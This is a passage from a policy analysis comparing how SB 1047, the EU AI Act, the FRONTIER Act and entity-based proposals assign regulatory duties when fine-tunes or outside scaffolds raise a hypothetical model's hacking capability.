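The first text excused a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. These modifications included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A hazardous capability counted even if it emerged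 only after outside experts fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it. A developer therefore could not rely on a low score from its own scaffold if the developer could foresee that a better scaffold would reveal a hazardous capability.

Later drafts renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The final text dropped the exemption and required every developer of a covered model (the bill's regulated class) to write a safety protocol before training, including how its tests would assess the risks from post-training modifications. Outside additions, which had earlier affected whether a developer was exempt, now affected what it had to test.

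The bill also covered models used in other people's products. The final text's "covered model derivative" included copies of a model that were unmodified, had post-training modifications, had smaller amounts of fine-tuning, or were combined with other software. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or one of its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from a model combined with other software counted only if the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. This test resembles running a framework with several models to see how much each one contributes.

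The rule for when a fine-tuner became the developer also changed between drafts. Under the first text, a modified copy remained a derivative no matter how much training someone added, and only an independently trained model was not a derivative. A later draft set a threshold for fine-tuning of more than 25% of the original training compute. In the final text, a fine-tuner became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

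SB 1047 only partly reflected the capability view. The first text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also models reasonably expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The final text's initial definition required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. Under that definition, a framework could make a covered model's developer responsible for more, but it could not make a smaller model a covered one. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. Supporters of the capability view make the same complaint about compute thresholds. The veto left California with no such law until SB 53.

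### Whether a developer could plan for it

The fixed view's objection, that a company cannot plan around a status that strangers can change, is weaker against the EU's version. Designation requires a decision by the Commission, so a developer would not unknowingly fall into the class just because someone released a new framework. The Commission must weigh all the Annex XIII criteria, so one surprising score is unlikely to decide the outcome. A competitor who built a scaffold to push M over a threshold would still have to convince the Commission that M was equivalent to the most advanced models.

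Under those protections, a developer no longer has to guess what outsiders will build, but it now has to guess how the Commission will judge the result, because the guidance calls for case-by-case assessment and the agent policy is still preliminary. This uncertainty is greatest for companies whose models are just behind the leaders and matters little to those whose models are far below every plausible threshold.

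Defenders can also point out that compute rules offer less certainty than they appear to. A model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP could still enter the class if the Commission lowered the threshold or designated the model.

A regulator could make a capability rule more predictable by publishing its terms in advance. For example, it might count only scaffolds that have been public for three months, that its own staff have reproduced, and that cost less than a stated sum per task. It could also publish the test and require a score clearly above the line, so that M would be covered at 58% but not at 52%. These terms would make the rule more predictable only by making it respond less to what the model can now do. The three-month wait would leave people exposed to the improved model for that long, and the cost limit would exclude scaffolds that only a well-funded attacker could afford.

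### Model M under a capability rule

M's position depends heavily on which capability rule applies. Assume, as before, that the leading model scores 72% at M's release and 90% with the outside framework.

| Rule | M with the outside framework (58%) | The other firm's fine-tune (54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 50% | Inside, once the framework is available | Inside, as a separate version |
| EU high-impact capabilities, same scaffold for all models | Outside, 32 points behind the leader | Outside, 18 points behind even the leader's release score |
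| EU designation, broad reading of criterion (e) | Possible, if the Commission finds equivalence on the whole | Possible, on its own criteria |
| EU designation, narrow reading of criterion (e) | Unlikely, unless M's reach is large | Possible, because the new weights have new capabilities |
| SB 1047, final text | Outside, since M used too little compute | Outside, for the same reason |

Under the fixed line, M's developer takes on the duties for both the hosted and the downloadable versions, which is the result the danger argument supports. M probably would not be designated under the EU's rules, even on the broad reading, because M with the best public framework is still far behind the best model with the same framework. Designation would be likely only if M had a wide reach or happened to match the leaders in a particular skill.

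The fine-tuned version is a harder case for this view. Its 54% comes from weights that M's developer did not make and may never have seen. A rule based on capability can easily place the new version in the class, but it does not determine whether M's developer or the firm that did the fine-tuning should be responsible for the new version's regulatory duties.

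## The view that status passes to whoever adds the capability

On this view, the duties go to whoever made the model more capable. The firm that fine-tuned M is responsible for the version that scores 54% on the hacking test, the group that wrote the framework is responsible for the 58% score, and M's developer keeps the status it had at release.

### The case for putting duties on the modifier

The firm chose the training data, ran the fine-tune and saw the new score before anyone else. It can test the new version, add safeguards or decide not to release it, whereas M's developer may never see the new weights. If the firm sells the new version, it can also use the revenue to pay for testing.

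Exempting modifiers would leave a gap. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, neither the organisation nor the developer would have any for the more dangerous model, because the organisation did not develop the original and the developer did not do the fine-tuning. A company could exploit this gap. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

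Hacker and Holweg also suggest a way to find out whether the developer or the modifier caused a problem. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, it can use that copy to rerun the request that produced a harmful answer. If the base model behaves properly under standard test conditions, the fault probably lies in the customisation. They propose that the developer test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test the adapted version in its intended setting.

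This method works less well when several additions combine. Suppose someone runs the fine-tuned M inside the outside framework and it scores 75%. If we count the fine-tune first, it added 23 points and the framework added 21. If we count the framework first, it added 27 points and the fine-tune added 17. Neither order is more correct, so a rule that puts duties on whoever added the capability also needs a way to divide a joint gain. The firm and the group may not know that anyone has combined their work.

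The case is also weaker for people who publish their work for free. The framework's creators measured the 58%, so they knew of the gain first, but they earn nothing from it and cannot choose who downloads it. Williams and colleagues add that modifiers may know too little about how the original model was built to identify the risks of their changes. Hacker and Holweg themselves make an economic argument for keeping heavy duties on original developers. They say the law should burden whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and one company can act at the source more cheaply than a thousand can act downstream. Their proposal therefore divides the work between developer and modifier, and the modifier's share grows as the changes become more extensive and the possible harm more serious.

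### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

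The Commission chose a relative figure so the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so training a model ten times larger on the same data takes about ten times the compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have used absolute thresholds for compute and cost.

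Many modifiers do not know how much compute the original developer used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

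A modifier's duties depend on the status of the original model. If that model was outside the systemic-risk class, the modifier has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used. It must also appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

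For M, a third of the original compute is 2×10^24 FLOP. The firm used 3×10^22, or 0.5% of the original compute, and would have needed about 67 times as much to reach that threshold. The framework's developers used no training compute, so neither they nor the firm become providers by this indicator. A much larger modification could do more than make the modifier a provider, because the Commission also counts the compute behind existing weights when someone builds a new model from them.

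| Compute that another firm adds to M (FLOP) | Total behind the new version (FLOP) | The firm's position by compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10^22, as in the actual fine-tune | 6.03×10^24 | Not a provider |
| More than 2×10^24, up to 4×10^24 | Between 8×10^24 and 10^25 | Provider, with duties limited to its changes |
| More than 4×10^24 | More than 10^25 | Provider of a presumed systemic-risk model, with all the upper-tier duties |

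The fallback figures can change the result. If M's developer kept its training compute secret and the firm could not estimate it, the threshold would drop sixtyfold, from 2×10^24 to 3.3×10^22. The firm's fine-tune would then be at 90% of the threshold. A fine-tune of 4×10^22 would make the firm a provider in that case, but not if the developer had published its figure. An outsider can work out how many parameters an open-weight model has from its weights, but not how much text its developer trained it on, so an outsider's estimate of the training compute may be rough.

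The guidelines contain no rule for adding up modifications by different firms. If three firms each added 10^24 FLOP to M in turn, together they would have added half of its original compute, though no single firm would have added a third.

### Whether the general test reaches M's modifiers

The one-third figure is only an indication, so a smaller modification might still count if it changes the model significantly. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, takes this reading. It treats the general test as the overarching rule and warns that the compute figure may miss modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks without much computation. The firm that fine-tuned M raised M's score on a dangerous skill by 23 points, which a regulator could reasonably call a significant change in capabilities.

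The firm could reply by citing the European Commission's FAQ. There the Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will not give developers a provider's duties. But neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are binding. In the guidelines, which are more detailed, the Commission insists on case-by-case assessment, so the firm cannot be sure of its position.

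Winning that argument would achieve little for a regulator worried about hacking. M is outside the systemic-risk class, so the firm's version would not be in the class merely because it derives from M. The firm would have to describe its fine-tune, respect copyright and summarise its data, but it would not have to test whether the new version helps criminals. To impose that duty, the Commission would have to designate the fine-tuned version as a systemic-risk model in its own right. In general, a modifier takes on the heavy duties only if the original model already carried them or the new version qualifies independently.

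The framework's developers are harder to regulate as model providers, because a provider has to put a model on the market and their software contains no weights. Hacker and Holweg explain that someone who builds a model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, not of a model, and that outside the high-risk uses their main duties are to be transparent with users and give staff basic AI training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Act's definitions leave doubt about where a model ends and a system begins, and therefore about who owes which duties.

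A regulator might also be able to assign provider status based on branding. The Act makes anyone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system its provider, and Hacker and Holweg would extend this by analogy to general-purpose models. On their reading, a company that offers someone else's model as "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but one that calls it "UnicornGPT" does not. If the framework's developers bundled M with their software, their status could depend more on the product's name than on the 27 points they had added.

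### Measuring how far a modified model has moved

A regulator applying the general test needs some way to judge whether a change is significant. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes directly comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published the paper in a collection of outside studies on such questions. The paper represents its authors' opinion, not the Commission's.

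One of their methods gives each version a profile of capability levels in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences. If C_o,i is the original model's level in domain i and C_a,i is the altered model's, the distance between them is

d = |C_o,1 − C_a,1| + |C_o,2 − C_a,2| + |C_o,3 − C_a,3| + |C_o,4 − C_a,4|.

A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance d exceeded some limit. Distances add up as long as later changes do not reverse earlier ones, so a regulator could see that small changes by successive modifiers had together produced a large one.

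The other method compares the two versions' answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp the expected agreement, then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose both versions of a model answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.653. If the two versions agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.9 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Identical and fully confident answers would give 1, and unrelated models would give 0. The regulator would treat the model as new if CAPA fell below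 a limit.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. They accept that a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. This is a serious weakness for models like M, since a fine-tune that made M much better at hacking and little else would hardly change its profile. Comparing answers in one field, such as computer security, would be more sensitive to that kind of change. But CAPA is designed for multiple-choice questions, whereas a realistic hacking test requires a model to break into something. CAPA's designers have proposed an extension to other formats but have not tested it.

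Both measures also don't show whether a change made the model more or less capable. A fine-tune that made M worse at hacking could move it as far from the original as one that made it better, so a regulator would still have to assess whether the new model was more dangerous.

Testing every modified model would be slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper proxies, such as the compute or data used for fine-tuning. They propose experiments to test how well these proxies predict a change in behaviour, and leave the choice of limits to policymakers. The one-third rule is also a compute proxy, which the Commission supports with an expectation about what that much compute will do, not with experimental results.

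They class scaffolds, tools and better prompts as techniques that do not directly modify the model, though these may improve its performance on some tasks. They also leave open how far a regulator should take account of the software around a model. If a regulator tested M in the third-party framework, M's behaviour would look very different, but its weights would be the same.

### Modified high-risk systems

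The AI Act has a more developed rule for finished products. An AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products or has a listed purpose in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

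Under Article 25, another party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. EU machinery law similarly treats a change as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

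This test doesn't depend on training compute, so it can apply to scaffolds. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, lists external tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that may affect a high-risk system's compliance. A third party that adds a scaffold to such a system could therefore become its provider.

In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the system for every advertised job, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering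 the score alters no code or training data, but could still change the risk to applicants.

In another case, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and the others use its results, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthetic doses, raise alarms on the ward and allocate beds. The vendor of the risk system updates it under a plan that its assessment already covered, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system may become less reliable, because its vendor validated it against the old scores. The combined system could therefore become riskier without any vendor making a change that triggers a new assessment.

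CERRE also considers a general-purpose chat system whose provider adds external tools, planning and reasoning, which let it act much more independently. Once a company connects it to internal systems, it might begin to take part in hiring decisions although nobody assigned it that work. Article 25 depends on someone changing the system's purpose, but here the purpose emerges from what the system does. The original system was not high-risk, so there is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare it with. CERRE concludes that the rule fits such cases poorly and asks the AI Office for guidance on who should be responsible. If an outside framework added the same features to M, the candidates would include the framework's developers, the system's provider and the company using it.

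Commentators disagree even about simple uses. Hacker and Holweg hold that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether the rule covers HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs while ranking the candidates themselves. It warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE's members include companies with a direct interest in the answer, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series in which its report appeared.

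Changes are harder to identify in agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider cannot tell normal variation from a real shift in behaviour unless it can reconstruct which tools the agent chose and what it had in memory. It recommends saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour drifts beyond a set limit, but the law does not specify one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning, but leaves it to lawyers to decide whether that requires a new assessment.

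Article 25 requires the original provider to help the new one with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider what it has done, so the original provider may never learn that its responsibility has passed to someone else.

These rules were still changing when CERRE wrote in June 2026. EU legislators had reached a political agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would delay compliance with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, but had not formally adopted it. The AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE suggested that the office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates had together become substantial. The one-third rule also leaves open how to treat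 such a series.

Article 25 covers neither of M's modifiers, because software for finding security flaws does not clearly fall under any of the listed high-risk purposes. The rule would also be hard to copy for models because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, general-purpose models have no intended purpose against which to measure a change. A developer could in principle assess a certain amount of fine-tuning in advance, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how much that amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

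### Regulating modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three options for dealing with modified models, and governments can combine them. Their definition of a downstream developer includes people who write scaffolds, so their analysis covers the framework's authors, whom the one-third rule leaves out.

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, by making them register, document their changes, test the modified model or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But thousands of developers modify models, and many of them are small. Some would leave the market, others would ignore the rules, and regulators would struggle to check them all.

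Regulating upstream developers would keep the number of regulated companies small. The law could require a developer to test how outsiders might improve its model, leave a safety margin for likely improvements, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, or limit fine-tuning to, for example, 10% of the original training compute. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and even the developer of a hosted model cannot predict every modification. A developer might also respond by forbidding useful, harmless modifications.

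The remaining option is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. Courts can deal with risks that no legislator anticipated, but only after harm has happened. Victims may also find it hard to prove which company's work was at fault, and the law in this area develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, in any country that regulates upstream developers, requiring those developers to consider likely modifications. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate a few of them. Under the test they sketch for choosing those few, a modifier of an already regulated model would have duties if it had knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe its work could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons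 might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks from high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the increase.

M fails the opening question because it is outside the regulated class, so neither of its modifiers would have any duties. Williams and colleagues intend this result, since they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to more models. If M had been in the class, the gains of 23 and 27 points could have brought both the firm and the framework's developers within the test. This would go well beyond the Commission's one-third rule, but the developers would have to judge whether their own work made M dangerous.

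Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries handle modified products. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show regulators that it is equivalent to the original. In the US, the generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The EU and UK require only notification for a minor change to an approved medicine, but prior approval for one that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. In aviation, a company that designs a fuel-saving winglet needs a supplemental type certificate before anyone can fit it to a certified aircraft. The company must show how the winglet affects the whole aircraft, and an extensive redesign may need a new certificate. A similar rule for AI would let small changes through with little or no oversight, and require whoever proposes a major one to test the complete modified model.

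In both industries, the regulator has already examined the original product, so the modifier has an approved standard to meet. The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release, but the developer of a systemic-risk model must at least assess its risks, and a modifier could test its own version against that assessment. M's developer did not have to make one, so the firm and the framework's developers would have to assess the risks from scratch, knowing less about M than its developer does.

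## The view that duties should attach to companies, clouds or agents instead of models

Some writers think regulation should depend much less on which class a model belongs to and who put it there. The outside framework raised Model M's score on the hacking test from 31% to 58% without changing its weights, and a better framework could raise it again next month. If duties attach to models, each rise would reopen the dispute over whether the gain counts, who it should be attributed to, and how far the leading model has advanced in the meantime.

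Weights also do nothing until someone runs them. An attacker has to combine M with a framework and tools to make an agent, give the agent network access, and pay for the computation. The law could put duties on the firm that sells the combination, the companies that do the most advanced AI work, the person who launches the agent, or the cloud provider that hosts it. A regulator could enforce any of these duties without first deciding M's regulatory class.

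### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues set out the fullest version of this argument in their June 2026 position paper. They call improvements that do not come from a model's initial training or its developer's standard further training "non-model gains". One kind, inference gain, comes from spending more computation on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. The outside framework and the other firm's fine-tune of M are both systems gains, even though only the fine-tune produced new weights. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something few people hold, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

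Rules about models depend on developers finding out what their models can do, and Goemans and colleagues think testing before release will become less and less effective at this. Testers stop when their budget runs out, and a user with a larger budget can go further. In experiments Goemans and colleagues cite, small models caught up with larger ones when given larger budgets. Standard tools add less as models improve, but complex systems of many agents can add more, so the developer of a better model has more combinations to anticipate. Restricted assets are a narrower problem because few actors hold them.

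One objection is that a scaffold can improve a weak model only to a limited degree. The best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that regulating the strongest models still covers the worst dangers. Goemans and colleagues reply that as weaker models become capable enough to be dangerous, many more people can do harm, even if the leading models stay ahead. This reply is more persuasive for dangers that grow with the number of attackers, such as break-ins at poorly defended companies, than for attacks that only the best system could carry out.

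Goemans and colleagues want to add to rules about models rather than replace them. They expect those rules to remain important for years and suggest improvements, such as forecasting gains that developers cannot yet draw out in tests. They think forecasting is most promising for inference gains, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns, and harder for scaffolds. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and Google both trains leading models and sells cloud computing. Some proposals would move work from model developers to other firms, while others would put new duties on Google itself.

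### Products, companies, agents and clouds

When a product is much more capable than the model inside it, Goemans and colleagues think the firm that provides the product should take at least some responsibility for the risk. The firm could test the product and add safeguards, much as model developers do now, especially if it built the product for coding, cybersecurity or AI research. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests covered and what they missed. The few products that matter are hard to find among the huge number that do not. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers one possible filter. Its definition of frontier AI includes both models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. M with its framework would probably not qualify, because the framework mainly improves one skill.

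Duties on companies would govern how they make decisions. A developer might have to hold an extra review before offering a model with much longer reasoning, or check whether a new scaffold could be misused before releasing it. Stricter versions would require companies to register or obtain authorisation. Goemans and colleagues admit that this approach works poorly for open-weight models and for work spread over many small contributors. Licensing could also protect established firms from competitors, and the internal procedures could become a formality.

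Duties concerning agents would cover what people delegate to them and how agents deal with one another. Examples include limits on what an agent can access, a unique identifier that lets others trace its actions, and tests of how groups of agents behave together. Goemans and colleagues claim only that such measures can reduce some of the risk. Identifiers would help most with agents whose operators have no reason to hide. A criminal running a downloaded copy of M would leave the identifier off, so identifiers would work in that case only if the services that agents use refused agents without one.

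Cloud providers could check who their customers are, look for signs of misuse in what customers run, or watch for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues find these methods most promising in combination. If an automated filter flagged dangerous content and the customer's computation also rose sharply, the provider could inspect selected records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. The identity check matters because a security firm testing its clients' defences might produce the same signals as a criminal.

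Critics say identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy law. Providers may need better technology for analysing data confidentially before they can monitor customers who run their own models on rented bare hardware. The computation that an attack needs may not stand out from ordinary use. Goemans and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible. The US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as not enacted.

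Ansari explains that checking customers is harder when they use models than when they train them, because training involves a few large customers who book long jobs, whereas software can send a provider enormous numbers of small requests. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at the point of use, and found that major providers already had the underlying technology for fifteen in production. That rating shows only that the technology exists. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, and the ratings do not cover models that people run on their own hardware.

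### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further than Goemans and colleagues. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, they would make a company's characteristics the main trigger for frontier AI law and give rules about models and uses a smaller role. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

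Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial institutions according to features such as size, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It regulates medicines product by product, because a pill rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since keeping it safe takes continuous work by the company. The comparison fits hosted models well. Downloaded weights, like the pill, have left the company's control, but outsiders can still make them more dangerous.

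Attaching duties to companies would also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing models, and a rule that required a full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model or system it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it called that decision releasing a model or putting an old one into a new system.

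They also worry that a capability trigger discourages companies from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one could bring them under regulation. Under a spending trigger, a developer could test M with every available framework without changing its legal status. This is an advantage over the rule that would put M in the class at 50%, though a company might still avoid tests whose results it would have to report.

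Some risks also do not come from any single model. A company might have a very capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data. Each might pass its own assessment, but the two could be much more dangerous together. A company might also let a rival state steal an important algorithm, which a rule about released models would not address.

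Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to escape these duties by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. They answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. On dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer" and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. That is a large gap here, because scaffolds matter most to the law when they make these companies' models dangerous.

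### Company size in current bills

American lawmakers have adopted company size without giving up the model test. California's revenue test, for example, matters only for developers that have trained a frontier model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, uses the same 10^26 threshold and then sorts developers by money. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers:

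| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously |

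The bill counts the money of affiliated companies together, which limits the use of subsidiaries. Its definition of a substantial modification covers changes in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. An outsider's framework would not obviously qualify, because it does not change the developer's offering. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use that power to respond if better scaffolds made smaller models dangerous. The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day.

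Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, comes closer to basing duties on the company alone. It has no compute threshold and would require a published safety plan from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model would count as the developer of the new version, but would have to publish a plan only if it had spent that much. In lawsuits, courts would consider who had both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct the AI system in the situation that caused the harm.

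### What a company rule misses

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree with much of this diagnosis. They argue that an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, so a classification made when a model or system goes on sale soon becomes a poor guide to those risks. But they object that laws that cover only large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies and organisations. They describe the laws of California and New York as shifting the trigger from the technology to the developer, although both laws still start with a compute threshold.

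Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in the EU, where the makers of third-party tools are often neither model providers nor AI system providers under the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the system's provider and its suppliers, and the researchers doubt that these will produce enough information or cooperation. Widening the rules would strain the regulator, since the AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in total in late 2025.

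Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, raises a problem that would also affect large companies. If models could keep learning as people used them, much of the control over the models' abilities would pass from expert developers to users who understood them far less. Rules about a company's conduct during development would then matter less. Wilf-Townsend still sees good reasons to regulate companies and treats continual learning as a possible future difficulty.

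Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, wants to keep the focus on models and improve the definition. Under this proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm and update the definition regularly. Maldonado objects to compute thresholds partly because they can treat equally capable models differently. A company-based trigger has the same defect, because two identical models would face different rules if one developer had a larger budget.

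### A volunteer and a large company

Suppose M's developer spends $400 million a year on AI research and has never trained a larger model. The developer falls below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which requires more than $1 billion in a single year. But its spending of $1.2 billion over 36 months exceeds the trigger in Ball's own draft. Its spending is irrelevant under the FRONTIER Act, since training M took far less than 10^26 operations.

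A lone volunteer who wrote the outside framework would owe nothing under any of the company rules. Ball's draft would require M's developer to publish a safety plan explaining how it decides when a model or system has changed enough to need new tests. The plan could leave M out if the developer explained why it thought M could not cause a catastrophe, but the 58% score would make that explanation harder to defend. The proposals for system providers could cover a firm that sold a product combining M with the framework. The volunteer sells nothing and may not have the money to test the combination.

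Now suppose the framework's author is a company that trains frontier models and spends $3 billion a year. Under the sample disclosure duties, it would probably have to report the framework as a decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, even though M belongs to someone else. No one would have to classify M first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have extensive duties for its own frontier models but none for M.

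Ball and Ramakrishnan cite scaffolding as a reason to regulate companies, but their sample trigger for regulation counts only spending intended to develop or train models. It would therefore not cover a software company that builds a scaffold and spends $3 billion a year on products but trains no models.

| Approach | Volunteer writes the framework | Frontier developer writes it | Software company that trains no models writes it |
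|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | No one has duties | The author discloses a substantial gain | No one has duties |
| Ball's draft | M's developer publishes a safety plan | M's developer and the author publish safety plans | M's developer publishes a safety plan |
| FRONTIER Act | No one has duties | The author has duties for its own frontier models only | No one has duties |
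| Duties on system providers | Any firm that sells M with the framework | The author, if it offers the combination as a product | The author, if it offers the combination as a product |
| Duties concerning agents | Whoever runs the agent | Whoever runs the agent | Whoever runs the agent |
| Duties on cloud providers | The provider, if the agent runs on rented machines | The same | The same |

Legislators could close the software company's loophole by counting money spent on scaffolds and agents, but that spending would be a poor guide to what a scaffold can do. A large training budget is a reasonable sign of a powerful model because leading models are so expensive to train. A volunteer with a good idea, however, may build a scaffold that adds as much to M as one from a company with a thousand engineers.

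Duties concerning agents and clouds avoid this problem because they depend on where M runs, not on who wrote the framework. A cloud provider might notice an attack from machines it rents out, and M's developer could watch for one on the hosted version. But if an attacker downloads M and the framework and runs both on private hardware, neither company would see the attack being prepared.

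## How much capability outsiders add

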